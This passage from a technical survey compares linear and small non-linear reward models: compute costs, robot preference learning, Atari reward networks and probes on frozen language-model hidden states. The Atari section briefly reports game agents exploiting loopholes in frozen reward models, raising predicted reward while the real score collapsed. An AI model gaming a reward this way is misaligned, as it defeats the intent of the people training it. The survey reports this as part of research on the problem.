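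Thinking Machines Lab estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as generating text with the same model. LoRA keeps gradients and running averages only for its adapters, so it needs only slightly more hardware than generation does. For many developers, the smaller hardware requirement matters more than the one-third reduction in operations.

"LoRA Without Regret" found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and that it worked much better when applied to all the weight matrices than to the attention matrices alone. The experiments covered supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not reward models, though one of the paper's arguments may carry over. In reinforcement learning, an episode supplies about one bit of information, and even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights in which to store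 it. A preference label also carries at most one bit, so a million pairs would hold less information than that adapter can store. Only an experiment can show whether the adapter would learn as well from those pairs as full fine-tuning does.

Activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, also take up memory. The backward pass uses them because each layer's weight gradient contains the layer's input X, and an activation function's derivative depends on the function's input. How To Scale Your Model counts roughly 20 stored vectors per layer and token. For a batch of 4 million tokens, 64 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, these vectors occupy 84 TB at 16 bits per value. By the same formula, a pair of 1,000-token texts takes 52 GB in a backbone with 80 layers, the number in Llama 3.1 70B. An MLP head that runs on every token adds one or two vectors to the 1,600 per token that this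 backbone stores.

Gradient checkpointing saves memory by keeping only some activations and recomputing the others when the backward pass reaches them. If the program keeps just the input of each layer, the 52 GB shrink to 2.6 GB, plus the working memory for the layer it is recomputing. This adds roughly one more forward pass, so full fine-tuning takes 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, and LoRA about 6 instead of 4. A program can also keep the outputs of the seven main matrix multiplications in each layer. It then recomputes only the attention between tokens and some operations on single numbers that take little compute, but it saves less memory.

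Training with LoRA still requires storing activations, because its gradients travel back through the model's layers. No gradients flow back through a frozen backbone, so the program can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them.

### Seconds or hours for 10,000 samples

*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) timed four reward models on the same task, with training on 10,000 samples and evaluation on 4,000. Two use stored embeddings of 2,048 numbers each from Gemma 2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. One of these uses LightGBM, which fits a series of small decision trees, and the other is a three-layer MLP with fewer than 0.6 million weights. In both, the trained part is non-linear and Gemma stays frozen. Training the other two sends gradients through a language model.

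| Reward model | Gradients through a backbone | CPU | Tesla V100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | no | 8 s | – |
| 3-layer MLP | no | 28 s | 33 s |
| GPT-2 | yes | over 2 hours | 879 s |
| Gemma 2B with LoRA, rank 8 | yes | – | 4,755 s |

The MLP trains slightly slower on the GPU than on the CPU, probably because it is too small to make full use of a GPU. Sun and colleagues did not time a linear model, but it could save at most the 28 seconds the MLP takes to train. Training Gemma with LoRA takes about 170 times as long as training the MLP. This ratio is only approximate because it uses a LoRA time of 4,755 seconds (1 hour and 19 minutes), while their text gives about two hours.

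The times for LightGBM and the MLP exclude the time needed to compute the embeddings. Sun and colleagues also report that 6 million forward passes of a 2-billion-parameter model take more than 100 hours on V100 GPUs, or about 0.06 seconds per pass. If each sample is a pair, the 14,000 samples contain 28,000 responses, which would take about 28 minutes to embed at that rate. Including that time, the first MLP trained on a new dataset is about 3 times as fast as the LoRA run. The full factor of 170 applies only to later models that reuse the embeddings.

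Sun and colleagues argue that the embeddings need no extra computation, because a language model already computes hidden states when it writes a response. This holds if the model that wrote the response also supplies the embedding and the developer can access its hidden states. Much of their own study did not meet the first condition, because they used Gemma 2B for the embeddings, while two of the three models that wrote responses were Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B. Gemma 2B had to read those responses separately.

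The case for reusing embeddings is stronger when many reward models are trained. On a server with 128 CPU cores, training and evaluating 6,000 LightGBM models took 4.9 hours, and 6,000 MLPs took 17.3 hours, with training sets of 500 to 10,000 pairs. At 4,755 seconds each, 12,000 LoRA runs would take 1.8 years on one V100. Reuse also speeds up evaluation. The best-of-500 test on 2,000 prompts, for three language models and two datasets, requires the 6 million passes mentioned above, and a reward model with its own backbone has to repeat them for every new version. With stored embeddings, scoring one set of a million responses usually takes less than a minute. The embeddings for that set take up about 8 GB at 32 bits.

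These savings come at some cost in accuracy when clean labels are plentiful, since a frozen backbone cannot adapt to the task.

### BaseReward's training run

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, trained a reward model for images and text at a much larger scale. Its backbone is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its head has two layers with a SiLU between them. They trained it on 2.8 million preference pairs from seven datasets, using 64 H100 GPUs and a batch size of 128, or about 22,000 steps per epoch. They chose a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ from four candidates. They also trained a second model of the same size on the same data, with Qwen2-VL-7B as its backbone, to combine the two by voting.

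The paper doesn't report how long the run took. To make a rough estimate, we have to assume full fine-tuning and an average length, say 2,000 tokens per pair. One epoch then takes 6 × 7 billion parameters × 2,000 tokens × 2.8 million pairs, or about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. If each GPU manages 400 trillion operations per second, around 40% of its peak, the epoch takes about 160 GPU-hours, or two and a half hours on 64 GPUs. Images can take thousands of tokens, so the real figure could be several times higher.

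The head would take up very little of the two and a half hours. The backbone's hidden size is 3,584, so a full-width hidden layer has about 13 million weights. Even if the program ran that layer on every token, it would add only about 17 seconds.

### Sharing work between responses

Developers can also save computation by processing each text fewer times. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses form 36 pairs, and scoring both responses in every pair separately would take 72 forward passes. Ouyang and colleagues instead put all the comparisons for a prompt into the same batch and scored each response once, which takes nine passes.

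The compute for the backward pass falls by the same factor. The derivative of the total loss with respect to a response's score is the sum of −σ(−Δ) for each pair the response won and +σ(−Δ) for each pair it lost. The program adds these terms before sending a single gradient through the backbone for each response. The loss and its gradient are the same as with separate pairs, whichever head is used. But the activations for all nine responses have to be in memory together, unless checkpointing reduces them.

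Ouyang and colleagues also chose this design to avoid overfitting. When they shuffled the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single epoch. Shuffling lets a response that appears in eight pairs contribute to eight separate updates.

InstructGPT's method still processes the prompt once per response. Yang and colleagues avoid this in a reward model for images and video. They concatenate the prompt and all N responses into a single sequence, with a separator between responses, and apply an MLP head with 1,024 hidden units at the last token of each response. The loss is cross-entropy over the N scores, which is the Bradley–Terry loss when N = 2.

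If a prompt has P tokens and each of its N responses has R tokens, separate scoring processes N(P + R) tokens and joint scoring processes P + NR. For a video prompt of 12,000 tokens with four responses of 100 tokens each, separate scoring processes 48,400 tokens and joint scoring 12,400, a ratio of 3.9. For a text question of 200 tokens with four responses of 400 tokens each, the totals are 2,400 and 1,800, a ratio of 1.3. Joint scoring therefore helps most when the prompt is much longer than the responses.

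The measurements fit this pattern. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on one H100, with Molmo2-4B as the backbone:

| Benchmarks | Reduction in latency | Reduction in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses | about 1.9 times | about 1.8 times |
| Four responses, images | about 2.0 times | about 2.3 times |
| Four responses, video | up to 3.9 times | up to 4.0 times |

When the number of responses rose from 2 to 16 in a further test on 30 videos, the time for joint scoring hardly changed, while the time for separate scoring grew in proportion. Input length depends on both the backbone and the material. Molmo2-4B averaged 2,636 tokens on the image benchmarks and 12,539 on the video benchmarks, whereas Qwen3-VL-4B averaged more tokens for images (4,896) than for video (2,180).

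All these figures come from inference. The proportional saving in training should be similar, because the backward pass runs over the same tokens, but Yang and colleagues give no training times. Joint scoring also makes each response's hidden state depend on the responses before it, through all the non-linear layers of the backbone, so the same answer can get a different score in a different position or alongside different responses. InstructGPT's batching does not have this side effect. Yang and colleagues shuffle the order of responses during training to discourage the model from preferring certain positions.

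### The cost of tuning a hidden layer

A linear head has no width, depth or activation function to choose. A developer who wants a good MLP head has to try several configurations, and if the backbone is trainable, each trial takes nearly as much compute as a full run on the same data.

Zhang and colleagues compared seven heads before choosing two layers with SiLU. They varied the depth from one to five layers and also tried Tanh and no activation function. By default, they run such comparisons on about 200,000 pairs, so the seven runs processed 1.4 million pairs per epoch, half as many as the final run. Yang and colleagues tested five activation functions and a linear head on 73,000 samples each. Each run lasted three epochs, so the six together processed about as many samples as one run on the full dataset of 436,000. The hidden layer did not noticeably slow down the final run in either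 project, but choosing it took about half as much compute as the final run in the first project and about as much in the second.

Both searches were small. Suppose a developer tries MLP heads with three widths, two depths and three activation functions, each with four learning rates and three random seeds. That makes 216 runs, compared with 12 for a linear head with the same learning rates and seeds. With Gemma 2B and LoRA, each run takes 4,755 seconds, so the linear runs take about 16 hours and the MLP runs about 12 days. On stored embeddings, each run takes 28 seconds, so all 216 MLP runs take about 1 hour and 41 minutes.

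Repeat runs with different seeds are easy to leave out of a cost estimate, but they are needed because the head's initial weights and the order of the data both affect the result. If two heads differ by half a point of accuracy after one run each, the difference may be due to chance. A linear head on a frozen backbone needs fewer repeat runs. Its loss is convex, so with some regularisation every starting point leads to the same weights, provided training runs long enough. If the backbone is trained too, this guarantee no longer holds and the linear head also needs several seeds.

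Learning rates do not carry over between training methods either. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning and changed little with rank. A developer who switches methods therefore has to search for a new learning rate, whether the reward head is linear or non-linear. In some of the lab's experiments, increasing the batch size also hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's.

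Comparing heads on stored embeddings and then fine-tuning the backbone with only the best one saves compute. However, the best head for fixed embeddings may be larger than the fine-tuned model needs, because a trainable backbone can learn some of the same interactions itself.

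## Reward models for robots and simulated agents

In control tasks, people compare two trajectories (recordings of what a robot or simulated agent did), and the reward model scores each one. These reward models are small and take little compute to train, but human answers are scarce because somebody has to watch both recordings. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimate 750 labels per hour, with clips that last only 1.7 seconds. A robot that adapts to one person may have only a few dozen answers to learn from.

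In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues published a method for learning linear rewards from well-chosen questions, and Christiano and colleagues trained deep networks on human preferences. Later researchers looked for intermediate models that could fit rewards more complex than a weighted sum without thousands of labels.

### Linear rewards on hand-designed features

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) worked on simulated driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They chose comparisons because people find it difficult to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or assign it a numerical reward.

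An engineer first has to design the features. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) lists seven for driving. Two decrease exponentially, one with distance from the centre of the lane and the other with distance from the edge of the road. The others describe the car's alignment with the road, its distance to other cars, its speed, whether it is in the right lane and whether it is reversing.

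The exponential features contain the non-linearity. If the only feature were the car's position across the road, a linear reward would be highest at the left or right edge, depending on the sign of the weight. With a feature that peaks at the centre of the lane, a positive weight rewards driving there. The reward is then linear in the features but non-linear in the car's position, and the engineer chooses the shape of the curve by hand.

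What remains is a handful of weights, few enough for a Bayesian estimate. The method starts with a probability distribution over all weight vectors w, for example a uniform one over those of length at most 1. After each answer, it updates the probability of every w:

new P(w) ∝ σ(w · (φ_chosen − φ_rejected)) · old P(w)

Each answer raises the probability of the weights that predicted it and lowers that of the others. The program represents the distribution with a random sample of weight vectors. Scoring a trajectory takes one dot product per vector, so the program can check thousands of possible questions before it asks one.

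Asking a person to choose between trajectories A and B divides the possible weight vectors according to which trajectory they give the higher reward. Sadigh and colleagues select the question that should remove the most volume from the set of plausible weights. If every answer is reliable and halves the volume, 1/32,768 of it is left after 15 answers. With four weights, and equal shrinkage in all directions, the range of each weight falls to 2^(−15/4), or about 7% of what it was. With 100 weights, it would still be about 90%. Well-chosen questions are most useful when the reward has few weights.

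In the driving simulation, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method converged faster than methods that did not actively select questions. They also proved an upper bound on the number of questions it needs and ran a study with real people.

Selecting each question separately makes people wait, so later versions select several at once. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), 10 people each answered 150 questions about driving and 150 about a robot that tosses an object, in batches of 10. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), an earlier version, reports the same number for driving and 100 for tossing, with four features in each task. These numbers are based on the resulting behaviour, not on accuracy on held-out comparisons. The driving scenario was also narrow,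 since the speed was fixed and the system controlled only the steering.

### Gaussian processes against linear rewards

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, compared linear rewards with a non-linear alternative that also works with few answers. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the scores of any set of trajectories as jointly Gaussian, with a covariance that depends on how similar their features are. Apart from a correction that sets the score of one reference point to zero, the covariance of the scores of A and B is

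exp(−θ · ‖φ_A − φ_B‖²)

where θ controls how quickly the similarity fades with distance. When a person prefers A to B, the estimated reward rises for A and for trajectories with similar features, and it falls around B. The reward can therefore peak anywhere in the feature space. The non-linearity sits between the features and the score, where a text reward model would have an MLP head.

Their method selects the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known. This favours questions whose answers the model cannot predict but the person knows. A question that compares two identical trajectories has zero information gain, because even somebody who knew the reward could only guess. Bıyık and colleagues note that the volume-removal method can produce such questions.

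The first experiments used a simulated annotator for the driving and tossing tasks, with up to 200 questions and five runs per setting. When the true reward was a quadratic polynomial, the Gaussian process predicted held-out comparisons better than the linear model. The linear model's results varied widely between runs because they depended on how well a linear function happened to approximate the true reward. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process later caught up.

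In their second experiment, the labels came from ten users who taught a Fetch robot a version of mini-golf with eight targets, to which each user had assigned different scores. The robot had no information about where the targets were. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were also the two features of the reward. Each user answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus 5 random questions as a test set. The robot then took the shot that each learned reward rated highest, and the user graded it from 1 to 9.

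| Reward model | Training questions | Accuracy on test questions | User's grade for the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | selected | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process | random | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear | selected | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. The Gaussian process with selected questions beat both alternatives on both measures at the 5% significance level. But each of the ten users answered only five test questions, so the accuracies amount to 37 correct predictions out of 50 against 31. The two methods with selected questions also used different questions. The linear model's questions covered only the edges of the range of possible shots, so its lower accuracy may be due to those questions as well as its linear form.

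In the last two rows, the linear model predicted as many answers as the Gaussian process with random questions, but users gave its shots a much lower grade. A linear function of speed and angle is always highest at a corner of the range, so it can rank many pairs correctly and still make the robot hit the ball as hard and as far to one side as possible. Bıyık and colleagues report no significance test for the difference in grades, which rests on ten grades per method, but the shape of the linear function explains it well.

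The task suited the Gaussian process because a user's favourite target could be in the middle. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward could have expressed any ranking of the targets if the distance to each target had been a feature. The robot would then have needed to know where the targets were. The Gaussian process reduces the work of designing features but doesn't remove it, because the computation becomes heavy when there are many features.

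*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) keeps the weighted sum but adds one non-linear feature, which a neural network learns from the user's own answers. Adding this feature made predictions on the test set more accurate than using the hand-coded features alone. According to the paper, all the features could be learned instead, but avoiding overfitting might then take too much data.

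### Reward trees against a neural network

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) compared two non-linear reward models on three simulated aircraft-handling tasks. Each model scores every time step from 30 hand-designed features, and a trajectory's score is the sum of its step scores. All the labels came from a simulated annotator that always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward. Each model had 10 runs per task, and each run used 1,000 preferences over 200 trajectories.

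A reward tree sends each time step through a series of thresholds, such as whether the altitude is below 50, until it reaches a leaf with a fixed reward. Gradient descent can't train the thresholds, so Bewley and colleagues build the tree in stages:

1. They fit one overall score per trajectory with the Bradley–Terry model.
2. They give each leaf the average of these scores per time step, weighted by how much time each trajectory spends in the leaf.
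3. They repeatedly add the threshold that corrects the most wrongly predicted preferences.
4. They prune thresholds that contribute too little.

The finished trees have about 20 leaves. The neural network has more than 70,000 weights in three layers of 256 units each. It uses leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

The main measure is regret. It is 0 if an agent that plans with the learned reward does as well as one that plans with the true reward, and 1 if it does no better than a random policy. A negative value means the learned reward worked better than the true one. The table gives the median over the 10 runs.

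| Task | True reward | Regret, network | Regret, tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow another aircraft | linear in three features | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase another aircraft | four features, with a penalty below an altitude of 50 | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | many features and several thresholds | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The tree did worst on the only task with a linear true reward, probably because it has to approximate a slope with steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap between trees and networks narrows as the true reward becomes more non-linear, but three tasks are too few to establish this. They did not test a linear reward model, although one could have matched the linear true reward exactly. Because they compared only two kinds of non-linear model, their results do not show whether these tasks need a non-linear model.

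On the first and third tasks, the trees predicted more preferences correctly than the network did, but the agents that used the trees performed worse. Bewley and colleagues conclude that reproducing a set of preferences and learning a good policy are different problems. Part of the explanation may be that overfitting inflated the trees' lead, since accuracy was measured on the preferences used in training and the trees are built to minimise errors on those preferences directly.

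Neither model performed much worse with only a quarter of the preferences, or with up to about 20% of the annotator's answers wrong. The tree's advantage is that people can read it. The best tree for the chase has 17 leaves and contains the altitude limit of 50, which the agent broke in 8 of 500 trajectories. It has no rule for the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, because its lowest distance threshold is 43.3. Finding such a gap in a network would take many test inputs.

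### Why Atari reward networks need regularisation

Ibarz and colleagues used no hand-designed features. Their reward model takes in four greyscale frames of an Atari game (28,224 pixel values) and passes them through four convolutional layers and a layer of 64 units before it computes the score. The non-linear layers therefore compute all the features on which the score is based. A weighted sum of pixels would be of little use here, because it would give a bright spot at a given position the same value whether the spot was a ball or an enemy.

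Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 labels each. In most runs, a simulated annotator labelled each pair of clips by comparing their game scores. In separate runs, contractors supplied either the full number of labels or half of it. Training began with 500 labelled pairs, and more labels arrived as the agent improved. The researchers set aside 37% of the pairs for validation and trained the reward network on 50,000 batches of 16. In runs without automatically generated extra labels, the network saw each of the remaining 316 pairs about 2,500 times before the agent's main training started. It could easily have memorised them by pixels that had nothing to do with the game.

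They use several measures against this:

- A penalty on large weights adapts during training. It grows when the validation loss is more than 50% above the training loss and shrinks when the gap is below 10%.
- Random noise on the pixels, with an amplitude of a tenth of the greyscale range, makes it harder to identify a clip by small details.
- A penalty on the squared scores limits their growth and keeps them centred on zero.
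- Dropout switches off random parts of the convolutional layers during training, so the score can't depend on only a few of them.
- The loss assumes that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time.

The last measure replaces the predicted probability σ(Δ) with 0.9·σ(Δ) + 0.05. For a mislabelled pair with Δ = −5, this lowers the factor in the gradient from 0.99 to 0.11, so the model can leave a few labels unfitted instead of distorting its reward to match them.

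Ibarz and colleagues report no ablation of these measures, so their results don't reveal which ones are necessary.

Regularisation doesn't help when the labels consistently reward something other than the game's score. The contractors made mistakes in 5–10% of their labels, which simulations suggest does little harm in most games but serious harm in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In that game the contractors also penalised deaths, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout* they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than agents trained on simulated labels in all three games, and did better only in *Beamrider*.

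A reward model did not need to fit the labels closely for the agent to play well. In the racing game *Enduro*, the loss stayed at more than four times its theoretical minimum because the model could not separate clips whose scores differed by a single point. But the model learned that crashes are bad, and the agent played well. However, when Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them, the agents in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. When labelling continued during training, the annotator could mark such behaviour as bad, and the problem did not persist.

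### Linear and network rewards on learned features

By 2025, researchers could also learn the features from other people's behaviour and fit only a small reward model to each new user. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, did this for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that signals what it is doing with videos on a screen, sounds and head movements. They let 25 people search through thousands of these behaviours to design their own signals. Everybody tried some behaviours on the robot and ignored the rest. The method, called CLEA, takes this as a sign of what people notice. It trains a network so that two behaviours that a person tried, A and P, get more similar features than A and an ignored behaviour N:

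loss = max(‖φ_A − φ_P‖² − ‖φ_A − φ_N‖² + α, 0)

The margin α sets how much closer A must be to P than to N. Training also uses triplets of two ignored behaviours and one the person tried. A variant, CLEA+AE, adds an autoencoder loss, which trains the features so that a second network can reconstruct the behaviour from them.

The preference labels came from 42 other people, who each ranked five behaviours ten times. Each ranking gives 10 pairs, so each person supplied about 100 pairs, and 70% of the data went into training. Dennler and colleagues froze the feature network and fitted two kinds of reward to each person's answers. One is a weighted sum of the features. The other is a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, which has about 99,000 weights when there are 128 features. In both cases the features are non-linear functions of the video, sound or movement, but only the network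 adds further non-linearity.

Dennler and colleagues never score the linear reward and the network on the same measure, so their results don't give a developer a direct comparison for choosing between a linear head and an MLP head. They report accuracy on held-out choices for the network and alignment for the linear reward. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the estimated weights and the person's "true" weights, averaged over the course of 100 comparisons. The true weights are unknown, so they use the feature vector of the person's favourite behaviour instead.

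With 128 CLEA+AE features, the network reaches an accuracy of 0.973 on videos, and the linear reward has an alignment of 0.275. Accuracy and alignment are different measures, so one can't be subtracted from the other. If feature differences were spread evenly in all directions, an alignment of 0.275 would correspond to an accuracy of about 59%. But the linear reward could be much more accurate than that, because learned features are rarely spread so evenly and a person's favourite behaviour may be a poor guide to the weights that best predict their choices. Scoring the linear reward's predictions on the network's test pairs would take little computation and give an accuracy that can be compared with the network's.

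How well linear rewards aligned depended on the features. With features from a variational autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct behaviours without using human choices, alignment on videos was 0.335 with 16 features and 0.033 with 128, but for head movements it rose from 0.207 with 8 features to 0.346 with 128. CLEA-based features gave the highest alignment in 13 of the 15 combinations of signal type and number of features.

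Dennler and colleagues also tested reward models without frozen features. They started the feature network from random weights and trained it together with the reward network on each person's answers alone.

| Signal | Accuracy, frozen CLEA+AE features | Accuracy, everything trained on one person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 0.973 | 0.938 |
| Sounds | 0.940 | 0.902 |
| Head movements | 0.971 | 0.569 |

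On head movements, the model trained from raw input did little better than guessing, which Dennler and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The reward network is the same size in both columns, so the cause was training the features, as well as the reward network, on only a few dozen pairs. Success on head movements did not require good features. A feature network with random weights, frozen from the start, was among the best, and after correction for multiple comparisons no frozen network differed significantly from the others. The random features evidently kept enough information about the movements for the reward network to use.

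Pretrained features were less successful in these studies. On videos and sounds, features from large pretrained models gave lower accuracy than CLEA+AE features. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tried parts of a pretrained image network in their Atari reward model and needed slightly fewer labels in only a few games.

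## Small reward models on a frozen language model

A small reward model for text can use stored embeddings from a frozen language model as its features. The language model's non-linear layers stay the same, so the reward models differ mainly in whether they are a weighted sum, a network with hidden layers or a set of decision trees.

In the most direct comparison, which used human labels, a small network scored 2.3 percentage points higher than a linear model. The comparison covered one dataset and one family of backbones. The larger studies tested either linear or non-linear models on frozen hidden states, but not both.

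### A linear model and a network on the same hidden states

A probe is a small model that predicts something from a network's hidden states. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained several probes to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The hidden states came from Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin took the states after the fourth pass and averaged them over the last 384 tokens of the conversation, which gives 2,048 numbers per reply. The preference pairs came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people chose between two final replies to the same conversation. Kirin trained the probes on 32,000 pairs and tested them on another 8,000.

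The linear probe is a logistic regression on the difference between the two replies' vectors, with no constant term, so it is exactly the linear Bradley–Terry reward model. The network also scores each reply separately, but its input is only 512 numbers per reply. These are principal components, the hidden state's coordinates along the directions in which hidden states vary most. For a fair comparison, Kirin fitted a linear probe to the same 512 numbers.

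| Model | Input per reply | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer reply | length | 51.8% |
| Linear | 2,048 numbers | 61.5% |
| Linear | 512 components | 62.5% |
| Network, scores each reply separately | 512 components | 64.9% |
| Network, takes both replies together | 512 components | 65.6% |

On the same input, the network is 2.3 points more accurate than the linear probe before rounding (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.1), a difference of about 180 of the 8,000 test pairs. The interval accounts only for the sampling of test pairs, so the lead could be larger or smaller with another dataset or backbone.

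Part of the network's lead over the linear probe may come from tuning rather than the hidden layer. Kirin chose the network's width and regularisation on validation data and averaged its score over five training runs, which often raises accuracy slightly. The main linear probe was a single fit with a preset penalty. But the search picked the smallest width and strongest penalty tested, so a smaller or more heavily regularised network might have done better.

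Compressing the input from 2,048 to 512 numbers raised the linear probe's accuracy by about one percentage point. The larger probe had probably overfitted slightly, even with 32,000 pairs. Adding the hidden states from the other three passes, which brought the input to 8,192 numbers, didn't help, and accuracy was 60.6%.

The other reward models in this comparison give each reply its own score. The network in the last row of the table takes both replies together, so it can represent preferences that separate scores cannot, such as a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Its lead was 0.7 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4, and Kirin had decided in advance to treat such a result as unresolved. In two further comparisons, the differences were −0.3 and 0.0 points. Scoring each reply separately therefore seems to lose little accuracy here.

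All these accuracies are low. Some of the errors must come from inconsistent human choices, and others from a lack of information in the averaged hidden states, but the experiment can't separate the two.

### Testing errors larger than the effect

The figures in earlier versions of Kirin's paper were much higher, at 95.2% for a non-linear evaluator with 4.7 million parameters and 84.5% for a linear probe. Kirin has withdrawn both.

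The evaluator takes two replies in order, and the original test always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin reran that test, accuracy was 94.9%, but it fell to 19.2% when the replies were swapped. In 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator chose whichever reply came first. Averaging its scores over both orders gives 64.7% accuracy, about the same as the small network's, though on different test pairs. A reward model that scores each reply separately cannot have this bias because it doesn't use their order.

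Another cause of the linear probe's 84.5% was that the test data contained rows Kirin had derived from the training pairs, so the probe could do well by remembering them. The second version of the paper fixed this but cut off the ends of long conversations, which removed the final replies and left 7.7% of the test pairs with two identical texts. This lowered the linear probe's accuracy by four to five points, about twice the difference between the linear probe and the network, so a mistake of this kind can easily make a comparison of small reward models come out wrong.

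### Other linear probes for preferences

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) reports a higher figure, an F1 score of about 0.8, for probes fitted to MT-Bench, a set of questions with pairs of chatbot answers. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The probes also do better than prompting the language model to name the better answer, and both methods take two forward passes per pair.

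The result is weak evidence about linear reward models, because the prompt contains both answers and the backbone can compare them in all its non-linear layers before the probe computes its weighted sum. Such a probe cannot score a single response, so a developer would need to supply a second response to compare with each one a policy writes. The labels are also less noisy than those of HH-RLHF, since each is the majority vote of a panel whose members agreed with one another 80% of the time.

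*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits a separate linear probe at every layer, using the difference between the last-token hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. Each pair enters the training data twice, once as chosen minus rejected with label 1 and once with the sign reversed and label 0. The mirrored copies push any constant term to zero, so each probe is again a linear Bradley–Terry reward. The pairs come from UltraFeedback, whose labels are AI feedback rather than human choices.

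Probes trained on a small set of labeled pairs can also label more pairs for fine-tuning a language model. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses them this way and argues that the method works because pretrained models already encode preference information. Kirin's results support that claim only weakly, since a probe that is right 61.5% of the time would mislabel almost four pairs in ten.

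### Linear rewards for correct answers

Linear models do much better when the label is whether an answer is correct. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B solve competition problems from the MATH dataset. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a solution and reduced the average to 50 principal components. They separated correct from incorrect solutions with linear discriminant analysis, which fits a weighted sum and a threshold. In five-fold cross-validation on 3,000 instances, accuracy was about 80% at every layer.

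In the later experiments Llama solved 47.2% of the test problems at the first attempt, so always predicting "incorrect" would be right about 53% of the time. The probe is clearly more accurate than that, but part of its accuracy may come from recognising hard problems, which doesn't help a reward model identify which of two solutions to the same problem is right.

Best-of-N avoids this difficulty, because all the candidates answer the same question. For this purpose Guo and colleagues built a reward model called SWIFT. It joins the hidden states of all layers into one long vector h_t for each token t and computes two weighted sums of it:

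r_t = w · h_t + b

g_t = σ(u · h_t + c)

Here r_t is the token's reward and g_t is a gate between 0 and 1. The score of the whole solution is the average of the token rewards, weighted by the gates:

R = (g_1·r_1 + … + g_T·r_T) / (g_1 + … + g_T)

For Llama 3.1 8B, h_t has 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 numbers, so the two weighted sums need about 270,000 parameters. The versions for the study's other two language models have 180,000 and 300,000.

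Guo and colleagues describe SWIFT as linear, which is true of each token's reward but not of the final score. If all the gates were equal, R would be a linear function of the average hidden state. But the gates depend on the hidden states, so one token can count for more than another. If two tokens have rewards of 1 and −1, the score is 0 with equal gates but 0.8 with gates of 0.9 and 0.1. Guo and colleagues report that this small non-linearity after the backbone improves performance.

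Each combination of language model and dataset has its own SWIFT model, trained on 6,000 questions with eight solutions each. Every solution is labelled correct or incorrect, so training needs no preference pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over three language models and over N = 4, 16 and 64. The last column gives the result for the best of six published reward models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

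| Dataset | SWIFT | EurusRM-7B, fine-tuned on the same data | Best published reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 57.5 | 51.1 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.0 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 72.8 | 67.9 | 70.2 |
| Imbue Code Comprehension | 71.7 | 63.7 | 62.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8 | 77.8 | 73.8 |
| CoinFlip (symbolic reasoning) | 93.3 | 93.2 | 72.0 |

SWIFT has the highest average on all six datasets. Each test used only 500 questions, though, so its leads over the fine-tuned model on GSM8K and CoinFlip are too small to be conclusive. On MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rises from 47.2% with a single answer to 55.4% with four, 59.4% with 16 and 62.6% with 64. The reward model can therefore distinguish better solutions from worse ones to the same problem.

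The published reward models are at a disadvantage because they were not trained on these language models' answers. The fine-tuned EurusRM-7B is a fairer comparison, since it was trained on the same questions and solutions. However, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA at rank 4 because of limited resources, and more thorough fine-tuning might have closed some of the gap.

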